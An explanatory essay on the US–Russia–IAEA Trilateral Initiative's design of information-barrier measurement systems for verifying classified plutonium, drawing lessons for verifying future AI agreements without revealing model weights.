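# The Trilateral Initiative (1996–2002) as a model for verifying AI without revealing secrets

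## What the initiative set out to verify

The Trilateral Initiative was a joint study by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world. It ran from September 1996 to September 2002 and dealt with plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the two states no longer needed for nuclear weapons after the Cold War. It aimed to let IAEA inspectors confirm that this material stayed out of weapons without learning how American or Russian weapons are designed. The experts settled on a sealed measuring system that showed inspectors only whether an item passed or failed a few agreed tests. Laboratories built and demonstrated such a system, but neither state signed an agreement to use it.

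People who want verifiable agreements on AI look at this history because they face a similar problem. If a government agreed to limit how it trains or runs AI models, a rival would want proof that it was complying. The evidence would be in data centers that also hold secrets the owner will not show, above all the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data center, so that an auditor can later have parts of the record checked in a facility that protects the owner's secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) raises the worry that states may be reluctant to let inspectors or their equipment near such information, but points out that states accepted the same risk in the nuclear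 case. The secrets involved in the Trilateral Initiative were about as sensitive as any that a state holds.

### The material and the parties

Fissile material here means plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative through all six years, defined it by isotope, a variant of an element with a particular number of neutrons. His 2003 book chapter, *Potential roles for the IAEA*, sets the threshold at 90 percent plutonium-239 for plutonium and 90 percent uranium-235 for uranium. Such material is useful to track because every nuclear warhead needs some of it and its only other practical use is reactor fuel.

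Much of the surplus was still in classified form, meaning that its shape, mass or composition would reveal how a weapon is designed. The clearest example is a pit, the plutonium core of a warhead. Once a plant has chemically converted the metal and blended it with other plutonium, the product no longer reveals the design and is much like the plutonium that the IAEA monitors in civil nuclear power.

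Both presidents had committed to international checks on this material before the initiative began. In April 1996 Boris Yeltsin told a summit in Moscow that a store under construction at Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals, would hold about 40 percent of Russia's weapons-grade plutonium and that Russia planned to open it to the IAEA. According to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* (2008), senior Russian officials approached the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, that year about joint work on disarmament, and Blix suggested a three-way exercise. Blix, the Russian atomic energy minister Viktor Mikhailov and the US energy secretary Hazel O'Leary launched the initiative on 17 September 1996. They set up a joint group to work through the technical, legal and financial questions, according to a press statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral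 Initiative* (1997).

The initiative was a feasibility study, and no state had promised to give anything up. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, stresses that it had no target tonnage, unlike other US–Russian programs of the period. It was meant to produce a framework that any willing state could use. The framework nominally covered both uranium and plutonium, but the experts developed measurements only for plutonium.

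### Why ordinary safeguards would not do

The IAEA already had an inspection system, called safeguards, designed to catch countries without nuclear weapons diverting civil material to build a first weapon. Under safeguards, a state declares what nuclear material it holds, and inspectors measure the material to check the declaration. Nearly every step of this process failed when applied to pits.

The first obstacle was that an inspector who measured a pit as thoroughly as civil plutonium would learn its mass and isotopic makeup, and with them part of the weapon's design. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo write in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, a 2010 history from the London research group VERTIC, that the experts reviewed every possible method, starting with those the IAEA already used, and concluded that all of them could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. The experts had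 also hoped to find a cruder technique that could not detect anything secret, but Shea reports in *The Trilateral Initiative*, a 2008 article, that they found none. It was therefore decided to take full measurements but hide the readings behind an "information barrier" that shows only a yes or no on a few agreed attributes.

The declaration was no easier, because the law limited what a state could disclose. Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids the recognized nuclear-weapon states from helping any state without nuclear weapons, in any way, to make or acquire them. Shea reads this duty as extending to the IAEA and any other multilateral body, since a design secret passed to an international agency has left the weapon state's control. National secrecy laws imposed similar limits. The United States could not lawfully declare the mass of a pit for an inspector to confirm.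 According to an IAEA press release (2001), the agency had to be able to draw "credible and independent conclusions", and each state had to make sure that the agency learned nothing about how weapons are designed or made.

The weapon states had safeguards agreements of their own, called voluntary offers, under which they chose which facilities to open. In 1993 the United States used its agreement to place ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium, all in unclassified form, under IAEA inspection. It could have taken the material back at will. Cliff and colleagues note that the IAEA carried out checks under these agreements only when it had resources to spare, which was not often.

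The parties decided early on to write a new kind of agreement rather than amend the voluntary offers. According to Shea's 2003 chapter, the amendments would have had to let weapon states withhold information and restrict inspectors, while countries without weapons went on accepting full inspection. That would have worsened an inequality that many of those countries already resented, and might have weakened the whole safeguards system. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer who worked on the legal side, said at a seminar summarized in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) that voluntary offers also have fundamentally different aims and that a state can remove what it has offered.

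### Four levels of verification

Crews take a warhead off its missile and store it, one plant takes it apart, another converts its plutonium and blends it into reactor fuel, and a reactor burns the fuel. The parties considered four points in this process at which inspectors could join.

| Level | What inspectors would accept | What they could vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only material with no classified properties left | The material does not go back into weapons |
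| 2 | Classified forms too, with no attempt to show that they are warheads or warhead parts | Weapons-grade material has left military use, while still in its secret form |
| 3 | Items presented as warheads or specific components, down to the model | The items are what the host says they are |
| 4 | Weapon systems from the start of dismantlement, or soon after | Particular warheads have come off their missiles |

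Level 1, which covered only unclassified material, was the easy option, and Shea wrote in 2008 that it would have needed no new framework. The 2003 chapter casts doubt on this, because it describes the voluntary offers as unsuited to disarmament even for unclassified material. The legal terms would therefore not have been routine, although the measurements were. The drawback of Level 1 was delay, since converting pits is slow and expensive, and inspectors would have had to wait outside until it was done. Shea estimated that disposing of the 68 tonnes of plutonium covered by the two states' 2000 agreement would take 25 years or more.

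At Level 3, inspectors would have tried to prove that an item was a warhead component. Shea describes two methods. One was to test for further signs of weapon origin, such as americium (which builds up in plutonium as it ages), the absence of oxygen (which shows that the plutonium is metal), or the presence of beryllium. The other was to record a radiation "template" for each model of component and compare later items with it. Templates might have been discriminating enough to let inspectors count components by model and so infer something about the remaining arsenal, which is why a weapon state might refuse them. Inspectors would also have needed some way to know that the item used to make each template was genuine.

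Level 4 would have added a record of each warhead's path to dismantlement. Inspectors would have watched crews separate warheads from missiles, noted serial numbers, applied seals and followed each warhead into the dismantlement plant. This would have linked verification directly to actual arms reductions, but it would also have directly exposed the weapons complex and raised the cost again.

The parties chose Level 2, which they thought hard but achievable. It let them bring pits under inspection years before conversion, and it did not rule out going further later.

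As Shea acknowledges, this standard would have left the IAEA unable to establish that the material came from dismantled warheads, or that an item declared to be a component was one. A host could have met it with weapons-grade plutonium that had never been inside a weapon. This matters little if the purpose is to shrink the supply of plutonium available for bombs, because a kilogram from a storeroom counts as much as a kilogram from a warhead. It matters much more if the purpose is to show that a state has dismantled a hundred warheads, which Level 2 cannot do.

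A higher level would probably not have closed the gap entirely. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* argues that inspectors may be able to spot a fake weapon with fairly high certainty, but cannot prove a weapon genuine without opening it and checking it against a clear guide. No state will allow that, because it would reveal the design. On this view, seeking absolute confirmation is hopeless and some uncertainty has to be acceptable. The parties accepted some uncertainty at the outset by narrowing the claim that inspectors would be asked to confirm.

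### Free to submit, not free to withdraw

Each state would decide what to submit, when, where and in what form. Once made, a submission would be irrevocable and inspection obligatory. According to Mayhew, the draft agreement gave only narrow grounds for ending monitoring. It would continue indefinitely unless the material met set conditions, such as being used up or so diluted that it was no longer usable for any nuclear activity.

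This combination made the scheme easier to accept, because neither government had to open its whole stockpile or reveal its size, and each could begin with whatever worried its security officials least. Since submitted material could not be withdrawn, even a small submission would have meant something. But inspectors could have verified only what the host chose to submit. They could not have determined how much plutonium remained in the weapons program, or whether the state was making more. Shea therefore treated the initiative as one part of a larger system that would also need a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons.

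### The "1 percent" reference

Verifying a store of thousands of sealed containers requires deciding how many to check and how often. The working group ideally wanted unattended instruments to monitor every item entering storage, but according to Cliff and colleagues, the experts could agree only on checking a sample of the stored inventory. To set the sample size, they had to assume how much missing material would matter. They took a breakout of about 1 percent of the monitored inventory as a possible sign of strategic change. The parties never formally adopted this figure, but it served as the working reference for sample sizes.

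Under the 2000 disposal agreement, each country was to give up 34 tonnes of plutonium, and 1 percent of that is 340 kilograms. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, so the reference quantity would be enough for more than fifty such bombs. That threshold would be absurd for a country with no nuclear weapons, but fifty more warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two states that still had thousands each. The choice of threshold is still political. An article on AI limits in the security magazine War on the Rocks makes this point about the nuclear test-ban talks, where governments based their rival numbers on how much remaining uncertainty they would tolerate, not on seismologists' calculations.

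The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the initiative's documents. Suppose that 1 percent of the items in a very large inventory are false, and that inspectors pick items at random. Each pick has a 99 percent chance of landing on a genuine item. The chance that 300 picks all miss the false ones is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05,$$

so 300 checks find at least one false item with a probability of about 95 percent. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for 95 percent is three divided by the false fraction. A threshold of 10 percent takes about 30 checks, and a threshold of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000.

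The 1 percent reference made sampling practical because, in a large store, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the store's size. If 100 of 10,000 containers are false, 294 checks are enough, and if ten of 1,000 are false, 258 are enough. Sampling saves little work in a small store, where inspectors must check 95 of 100 containers to catch a single false one. They must also check nearly all the containers in a large store if the aim is to catch one false container, which is roughly what a standard based on a country's first bomb would require.

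*If you can't trust then verify*, a proposal for auditing AI data centers, uses the same calculation to argue that 300 clean random checks a day would keep cheating below 1 percent of the workload. The proposal draws on US–Russian missile inspections but does not mention the Trilateral Initiative.

The 95 percent figure holds only if the host cannot predict or steer the selection and each check reliably detects a false item. If a check catches a false item only nine times out of ten, the number of checks needed rises from about 300 to about 330, which is tolerable. But if the host has found a way to make false items pass every time, no number of checks will help.

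## Measuring a secret object and reporting only pass or fail

Random sampling is only as reliable as the check on each sampled item. Under the Trilateral Initiative, inspectors would have had to make that check without seeing the item or any of the readings. The experts specified a machine for this, the AVNG (attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays). All three parties took part in the initial design, the United States paid for the machine, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it (Smith and MacArthur 2019, *AVNG*).

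### The three attributes

An attribute is an agreed, unclassified property that an item either has or lacks. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list three for the initiative:

- The container holds plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1.
- The mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold.

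The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 separates weapons-grade plutonium from the plutonium in spent power-reactor fuel, which contains far more plutonium-240. In a mixture of only these two isotopes, a ratio of 0.1 means about 91 percent plutonium-239, close to the 90 percent in Shea's definition of fissile material. Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues (2005) write in *Progress of the AVNG System* that the ratio must exceed the threshold. This is probably a mistake, since that requirement would select spent-fuel plutonium instead of weapons-grade plutonium and contradicts both the 2001 design and the finished machine.

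Langner and colleagues left the mass threshold open because they expected it to depend on the inventory. *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System*, by Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, gives the finished machine's threshold as 2 kilograms. A threshold spares the host from declaring the true mass, but one set far below that mass will also pass many objects that never came from a weapon. In *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, Göttsche and Kirchner (2014) mention one program that considered a threshold of only 500 grams. They suggest that its designers may have wanted genuine items to pass even when undeclared shielding lowered the reading.

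### One inspection from start to finish

A control computer makes the operator complete start-up checks in a fixed order before measuring the secret item. The operator may repeat an earlier step but cannot skip ahead. The checks include calibrating the gamma-ray detector, measuring background radiation and testing the neutron counter with californium-252, whose atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons, as those of plutonium-240 do. The machine will measure an item only if the background is low enough and the known sources give the right readings.

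Inspectors can calibrate a neutron counter with californium instead of a plutonium pit. Laboratories often calibrate an instrument with a sample that resembles the object they want to measure, but no inspector could independently verify a pit for that purpose. Göttsche and Kirchner simulated a neutron counter and found that its efficiency for californium differed by only 3.3 percent from its efficiency for a 2-kilogram piece of plutonium metal.

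The operators then load a sealed AT-400R, a steel storage container with polyurethane inside its walls. A hydraulic system moves it into the neutron counter, a hollow cylinder about half a meter across on the inside. The cylinder's wall contains 164 tubes of helium-3, a gas that absorbs neutrons, which lets the counter detect them. A germanium detector next to the counter records gamma rays. The design calls for both detectors to run at the same time, because the mass calculation needs both results and running them one after the other would keep secret data in memory longer.

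The gamma rays are used to check the first two attributes. Plutonium emits them at characteristic energies, so detecting those energies shows that it is present. For the ratio, the software compares neighboring peaks from plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, near an energy of 640 kiloelectronvolts. The container weakens both peaks by almost the same proportion, so their ratio barely changes. Rays at this energy also penetrate fairly well. Stopping half of them takes about 5 millimeters of lead, compared with 0.3 millimeters at 150 kiloelectronvolts.

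Gamma rays are much worse for measuring mass, because plutonium absorbs its own radiation. About 2.4 millimeters of plutonium metal stops half of the rays at 600 kiloelectronvolts, so the detector mostly registers the outer layer of a solid piece. Göttsche and Kirchner cite a gamma-only system that estimated 290 grams for a ball containing 2,230 grams of plutonium-239. For the same reason, the measured ratio describes the whole piece only if its composition is uniform.

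Neutrons escape from the metal much more easily. Each gram of plutonium-240 releases about a thousand per second by spontaneous fission. A simple count would be misleading because some of these neutrons split other atoms on their way out, which releases more neutrons, and plutonium oxide produces extra neutrons through a different reaction. The counter therefore records how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes. These three rates are enough to calculate the rate of spontaneous fission, the neutron multiplication inside the piece and the contribution from oxide.

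The result is the mass of plutonium-240 alone, and the gamma measurement is needed to turn it into a total. Take an invented item in which the neutron count indicates 120 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays show that this isotope makes up 6 percent of the plutonium. Then

$$m_{\text{total}} = \frac{120\ \text{g}}{0.06} = 2{,}000\ \text{g}.$$

Without the gamma measurement, the same 120 grams could equally come from 500 grams of reactor plutonium with 24 percent plutonium-240. ASTM's *C1500 08*, a standard test method for plutonium, uses the same approach, but with an "effective" mass of plutonium-240 that also includes the smaller neutron output of other isotopes.

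The software then compares the results with the thresholds. The invented item's ratio of about 0.064 passes, and its mass also passes if the agreed threshold is 1.5 kilograms. The panel has a red and a green lamp for each attribute, and all three green lamps light up. The inspector learns that the mass is above the threshold but does not see the figures of 120 grams, 6 percent and 2 kilograms. With the finished machine's threshold of 2 kilograms, this item would be exactly at the threshold, and random variation in the count would determine the color of the mass lamp. The parties therefore need a margin between the threshold and the items they expect to pass.

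### The information barrier

The barrier that hides the readings combines hardware, software and procedures. *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, which MacArthur wrote for the initiative's progress report, recommends several simple layers instead of one complicated shell, so that no single failure releases a secret.

The outermost layer of the AVNG is a metal-shielded room, about 3.7 meters long, that blocks radio signals. Inside the room, more shielding encloses the detectors, cables and electronics. Infrared sensors in the room detect intruders. Only the operator's panel is outside, connected by optical fiber.

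Signals cross the barrier through a few one-way paths. The output path protects the host because it can carry only the pass or fail results. The input path mainly protects the inspector. *The Effects of Information Barrier Requirements on the Trilateral Initiative* (MacArthur, Langner and colleagues, 2001) explains that the host's staff press the start buttons and, without a restriction, might use the same wires to send the analyzers some other instruction.

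The machine has two computers. One runs the detectors and does the calculations, while the other handles the doors, sensors and panel. Budnikov and colleagues describe a relay that physically disconnects the computers during a measurement. After the software compares the results with the thresholds and deletes the readings, the relay reconnects the computers so that the first can send the pass or fail result to the second.

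Langner and colleagues specified that secret data should exist only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. In their design, the programs are stored on read-only chips, and the computers have no hard drives. A separate device, the security watchdog, controls the power supply. If someone opens a door during a secret measurement, the watchdog cuts the power, which erases the data. Power returns only after the operators take the system out of its secure state and a delay passes. Smith and MacArthur note that the AVNG as built relied more on software to control information than earlier American systems had.

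The secure state is the default. In a second, open mode, a screen shows the full gamma-ray spectrum, the neutron data and the calculated mass, so that inspectors can watch the machine measure unclassified plutonium. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept*, by Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, describes unclassified samples in containers with two grooves around the outside, a pattern that ordinary wear could not produce. The open mode is available only when optical sensors detect the grooves.

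Watching the open mode is useful only if the machine works the same way when the screen is off. According to *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues), the designers ensured this by sending the container signal to the control computer and blocking all information from that computer to the measurement computer. The measurement software therefore has no input that distinguishes a test from a real inspection, and it runs the same steps in both.

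This secrecy makes faults hard to repair. Two earlier American prototypes had intermittent problems in secure mode that disappeared in open mode. Secure mode gave no diagnostic information, and Langner and colleagues report that engineers lost a lot of time looking for the causes. They suggested a private display of error codes for the host, with its own one-way barrier so that the inspector could be sure nobody was using it to tamper with the system.

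### Why the thresholds must stay fixed

A yes-or-no answer distinguishes two cases, so an inspector can expect to learn at most one bit from it. This is little if the question never changes, but it adds up quickly if the inspector can choose a new threshold each time. Suppose that an inspector knows only that a secret mass lies somewhere in a range 4,096 grams wide. Asking whether it is above the midpoint halves the range, and asking about the new midpoint halves it again. Ten answers divide the range by

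$$2^{10} = 1{,}024,$$

which leaves a window of 4 grams. The parties must therefore agree on the thresholds before the inspections and lock them into the machine.

Even with fixed thresholds, the one-bit figure needs some care. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, measure a leak by how much closer an inspector's beliefs move to the truth. For a secret property $\Theta$ and a displayed result $X$, the expected learning is

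$$I(\Theta;X) + D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{true}}(X)\,\|\,p_0(X)\big).$$

The first term is the mutual information, which measures how closely the result depends on the secret. The host can calculate it from the machine and its own warheads, and for a single yes-or-no answer it cannot exceed one bit. The second term measures how far the inspector's expectations $p_0$ were from the results that occur. The host can only guess this term, and it has no general upper limit. An inspector who gave a green light a 1 percent chance, when the item was certain to pass, would learn about 6.6 bits from seeing one. In a normal inspection the host has already declared that the item will pass, so the inspector should expect a green light.

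Macdonald and Kemp also show that an inspector learns more by measuring an object repeatedly, though each measurement adds less than the one before. A fixed threshold does not entirely prevent this. If an item is near the threshold, the lamp will be green on some runs and red on others, and the proportion gives the inspector a rough idea of how near it is. A wide margin and a limit on repeat measurements both help.

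Even a pass-or-fail answer can reveal something the host wants to hide. In *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues simulated the inspection of an imaginary item that contained cesium and either cobalt or yttrium. The host wanted to hide which of the two it was. The barrier displayed only "valid" or "invalid", depending on whether the radiation count fell within a set range. With one range, the answer revealed nearly 0.8 of the one bit the host was protecting, in the worst case. The worst case depends on what the inspector already believes. An inspector who had narrowed the options to a genuine item with cobalt or a fake with yttrium would learn the metal from the word "valid". With a narrower range, very little leaked. The host therefore has to check what each permitted answer implies about everything it wants to hide.

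### Getting both sides to trust the machine

The host must confirm that the equipment cannot leak secrets, which is called certification. The inspector must confirm that the equipment reports truthfully and that nobody has altered it, which is called authentication. The two aims favor many of the same choices, such as simple parts and complete documentation, but they conflict over who inspects the equipment last. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, point out that each side will want the final private inspection, since whoever goes last could undo what the other has checked.

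In practice the host has more control over the measurement than the inspector. The machine is in the host's facility, the host's staff operate it, and the host's laboratory built the AVNG. The inspector sees only red and green lights, which MacArthur, Langner and colleagues concede in *The Attribute Measurement Technique* do little to inspire confidence. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns that performance tests will not reveal a "hidden switch", a feature that makes equipment work correctly during tests but give false results in real use.

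The AVNG's developers responded with several partial remedies. The first was reference plutonium that inspectors were allowed to know everything about. Russian specialists made samples of known mass and composition, a second Russian institute measured them and sealed their containers, and American experts checked the data. The samples were used in the AVNG's 2009 demonstration, but they were plutonium oxide, and a pit is metal. Langner and colleagues had foreseen that any material an inspector is allowed to examine freely would differ from the secret items.

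Another remedy is to keep the design open. The readings are secret but the machine is not, so both sides can study every drawing and program. Modenov, Bulatov and colleagues (2005), in *AVNG System Software*, list open source code as a requirement, and they chose an operating system whose code was available. The builders also used standard commercial modules with well-defined functions. Open code helps only if the machine runs it, and MacArthur and colleagues warned in 2001 that a small piece of extra code would be fairly easy to hide in large analysis programs.

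Random selection addresses the gap between the design and the actual machine. The host certifies several identical copies, and the inspector picks one for the inspection and takes at least one other home to dismantle. Suppose, as an illustration, that the host supplies ten copies and has secretly altered five. The chance that the inspector uses an altered copy and dismantles a clean one is

$$\frac{5}{10}\times\frac{5}{9}\approx 0.28,$$

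and no other number of altered copies gives the host better odds. If the inspector dismantles three copies, the host's best chance falls to about 13 percent. This assumes that dismantling a copy exposes any alteration and that nobody swaps the chosen machine before use. The inspector also has to choose in advance, because Tolk rules out taking a machine away for examination once it has measured a secret item.

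Inspectors could also use a pulse simulator, an electronic device that imitates the signals from a radiation detector. They could then test the rest of the system with any simulated item, without depending on the host's samples. The simulator cannot test the detectors themselves, and MacArthur, Hauck and Thron wrote in 2012 that nobody had examined its use in detail. Thron and colleagues conclude that such measures each add some confidence but will generally not make it absolute.

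### The charge of security theater

Some specialists doubt that the layers achieve much. Johnston and Warner, professional testers of security equipment at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, wrote *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*. They use "security theater", a term from the security expert Bruce Schneier, for measures that look protective but would barely hinder a determined adversary. They think engineers can make a barrier reliable and keep it from leaking. They are much less sure that it can give inspectors believable results when the inspected country builds, controls and operates it, and say this problem "may not be solvable".

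Johnston and Warner support the charge with a list of 25 warning signs, such as heavy institutional investment in a technology and a failure to consult skeptics until development is nearly over. By their count, information barriers show 17 of the signs, and the rule that two people must be present near nuclear material shows six. These scores are weak evidence because Johnston and Warner assign them by judgment and admit that others could disagree, and because a project that shows many of the signs can still produce a sound machine. Their objection about control is harder to dismiss. They also report that many tamper-indicating seals are easy to defeat, which matters because random selection depends on nobody tampering with the chosen copy.

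MacArthur, Hauck and Thron offer a political answer. A host that cheats in one inspection may be the inspector in a later one, and either side can reject a design it does not trust. But they assume that both governments are committed to the agreement and expressly set aside the case in which one is not. A government that wants inspections is usually worried about that case. Johnston and Warner advise bringing in hostile testers early and repeatedly, and not letting developers decide whether to adopt their own system. They also see some value in theater, since it gets inspectors inside nuclear sites, where they can learn from informal observation.

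Later researchers have tried to reduce how much equipment anyone must trust. Modern chips contain millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, so dismantling a copy of the equipment might not reveal that a chip had been altered. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier built from about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or test individually. The system sends neutrons through an item and counts only those that arrive within agreed time windows. Only 15 of the parts carry the detailed detector signal. In a demonstration, the system distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake.

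This system compares an item with a trusted original and displays a count, so it also needs a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam to hide what the count would otherwise reveal. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute a bad part at the factory or during shipping. They have not yet worked out a certification procedure, or a way to authenticate the detector, its power supply and the cables.

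## From demonstrations to a draft agreement, and why work stopped in 2002

Weapons laboratories demonstrated several machines of this kind from 1999 on. The three most important demonstrations were in 1999, 2000 and 2009, and only the first was part of the Trilateral Initiative. None of the three measured a secret item with a machine that the host had certified and the inspector had authenticated.

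### Three demonstrations

American experts showed the first prototype in June 1999 at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. It tested the same three attributes as the later AVNG. The experts built several possible technical solutions into it to stimulate discussion, according to *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* (White, 2012). The neutron counter could hold only a one-gallon drum, and a Windows desktop computer analyzed its data with standard IAEA software. The United States had not certified the prototype for secret items, and nobody had authenticated it, so it tested the concept on material that needed no protection.

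The August 2000 demonstration, also at Los Alamos, was more ambitious. A US defense agency sponsored it separately from the initiative, and a Russian delegation watched the machine measure a real component of an American nuclear weapon. In about an hour, the machine confirmed six attributes: the three from the 1999 prototype, plus the age of the plutonium, the absence of oxide and the symmetry of the object. An object passed the symmetry test if the neutron count in each of eight detector banks was within 15 percent of the average. The mass threshold was 500 grams. It was already public that every American pit containing plutonium holds at least that much, so a green light for mass revealed nothing secret.

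The operators first tested two unclassified samples with the machine in open mode. One was an uneven arrangement of metal plates rich in plutonium-240, which should fail the tests for symmetry and isotopic ratio. The other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide, which should fail the oxide test. They then measured the weapon component in secure mode. Afterwards the Russians chose the oxide sample for a second measurement, this time in secure mode, to see whether the machine gave the same answers. Finally, the operators showed that the machine shut itself down if anyone tried to breach the barrier.

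American security officials had certified the machine for use at the site, so the demonstration showed that a host could accept such a measurement in front of foreign visitors. It gave the visitors much less assurance. White notes that the builders documented the machine as if Russia were going to authenticate it, but the Russians did not do so. They also had to take the Americans' word that the item came from a weapon, because any symmetrical piece of old weapons-grade metal above 500 grams would have turned on the same six green lights. Both American prototypes also had the intermittent secure-mode faults that engineers had trouble tracing.

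The AVNG took most of the following decade to build. According to the IAEA, the two governments were still preparing the contracts in September 2001. Budnikov and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the machine was nearly complete, but that the Russian laboratory was waiting for Los Alamos to export the measuring equipment. The laboratory demonstrated the AVNG at Sarov in June 2009, almost seven years after the initiative had ended, with funding from a separate US–Russian agreement on warhead safety and security. Russian officials had certified it for use there, but the IAEA, which was supposed to be the inspector, had not authenticated it. Mayhew points out that the IAEA would have to do so before the AVNG could be used in real inspections.

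Between 2005 and 2008, American laboratories built another system, mostly from commercial hardware and software. They hoped inspectors would trust products that a third party had developed for other customers. White concludes that using commercial products made the system easier to build but harder to authenticate. Each computer in the 2000 machine ran a program small enough to fit on a floppy disk, whereas the newer system booted from a disc holding about 400 megabytes, including a version of Windows.

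### The draft agreement and the planned sites

While the engineers worked on the machine, lawyers drafted a Model Verification Agreement, a template for each state's own agreement with the IAEA. Mayhew traces it to the standard safeguards agreement for countries without nuclear weapons, though the new text would have covered secret items and made submissions irrevocable. A second set of documents would have specified, for each facility, what the state had to report and how inspectors would work. The draft was in its ninth version by late 2001, and Shea writes that in November the two states were very close to agreeing to it.

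The parties had also chosen the first sites for verification. According to the IAEA (2000), by September 2000 they had held four rounds of talks on verification methods for the Mayak store, and talks were well advanced on K-Area, a plutonium store at the Savannah River nuclear site in the United States. A year later the parties were considering a third site, a plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, that diluted highly enriched uranium. Shea reports that by the end of the initiative they had essentially agreed on initial arrangements for Mayak and K-Area. The United States placed K-Area under its existing voluntary offer and said it would change the terms once a new agreement took effect.

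Storage was the simpler case because sealed containers stay where they are. The plants that would convert pits into unclassified material posed a harder problem because inspectors could not watch the work. The experts proposed treating the whole plant as a closed box. Inspectors would check each sealed container on arrival, confirm its tag and seal, and see the pass or fail result of the attribute test. A monitoring system around the perimeter would make sure that only these containers and the other materials needed for fuel went in. The material coming out would no longer be secret, so inspectors could measure it with ordinary safeguards methods.

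Inspectors would enter the plant once a year, under restrictions, to confirm that weapon components were not accumulating inside and that nobody had made a hidden opening. According to Shea, the experts thought this would be practical only if the states built the plants to jointly agreed plans. The parties never discussed specific agreements for doing so.

### What remained unsettled

Authentication was still unresolved, and part of the dispute was over who should supply the equipment. If the IAEA supplied it, the host would examine it by methods it would not disclose, and the IAEA would then have to satisfy itself that the host had not altered the equipment. Mayhew notes that a host that rejected the equipment might neither explain why nor return it. If the host supplied the equipment, the inspector would need a reason to trust it. The parties agreed that all three should take part in designing,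 building, testing and authenticating the equipment, but the initiative ended before they put this into practice.

They had not agreed on funding either. One unofficial estimate put the total cost of verification at $10 million a year, including equipment, inspectors and travel, or $250 million over 25 years. Estimates from 2001 put the cost of disposing of the plutonium at $6.6 billion for the United States and about $2 billion for Russia, so verification would have added about 3 percent. The amount was probably less of an obstacle than who should pay. In 1999 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed several options, including voluntary contributions, the agency's regular budget and a special fund with fixed shares. Chalmers (2015), in *The IAEA and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, explains that voluntary money can be unpredictable, while compulsory shares could look as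 if countries without nuclear weapons were paying to clean up after those that have them.

The third dispute was about when inspectors could stop. The draft let monitoring end once the plutonium was "practically irrecoverable", but the parties could not agree on what that meant. They disagreed most sharply in separate US–Russian talks on plutonium disposal, over a proposal to seal plutonium in glass together with highly radioactive waste. Russian experts objected that a state could too easily reverse the process. American experts replied that the radiation would be enough of a deterrent, especially since the United States had other plutonium that it could use without having to separate it chemically from waste. A better detector could not have settled whether recovery had to be impossible or just more trouble than a government would find worthwhile. Mayhew thinks that the parties could probably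 have resolved all three issues with more time.

### Why the governments stopped

In September 2000, the heads of the IAEA and the two national nuclear agencies agreed to meet a year later to plan implementation. In September 2001, they agreed to meet again in 2002 to oversee it. But on 16 September 2002, in a joint statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *HEU Removed from Serbia as Nuclear Terrorism Fears Remain High* (2002), they instead declared that the working group's task "has been fulfilled". They told their experts to start discussing further cooperation among the three parties "without delay" and scheduled another meeting for September 2003. According to Mayhew, no such discussions took place.

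The working group's final report supported the verdict of success, stating that the group had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from verifying plutonium released from the weapons programs. This is defensible as the conclusion of a feasibility study, since the experts had a measurement method, a nearly finished legal text and a working demonstration from 2000. But Shea had written the year before that authentication remained the agency's most challenging task. The AVNG did not yet exist, and no inspector had authenticated any of the prototypes. The verdict makes sense only if it meant that the experts knew of no obstacle in principle.

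Shea blames the initiative's end mainly on the new governments in Washington and Moscow. In 2000, NPT members adopted a 13-point disarmament agenda that called for completing and implementing the initiative. After George W. Bush took office in January 2001, his administration announced that it did not support this agenda. Vladimir Putin's government was also less supportive than Yeltsin's had been.

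The dates complicate this explanation. In September 2001, eight months into Bush's presidency, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham committed his department to finishing the agreement. He said the initiative might be more important than ever after the 11 September attacks. Either the administration changed its mind over the following year, or the energy department had been more enthusiastic than the White House all along. The public statements fit both possibilities.

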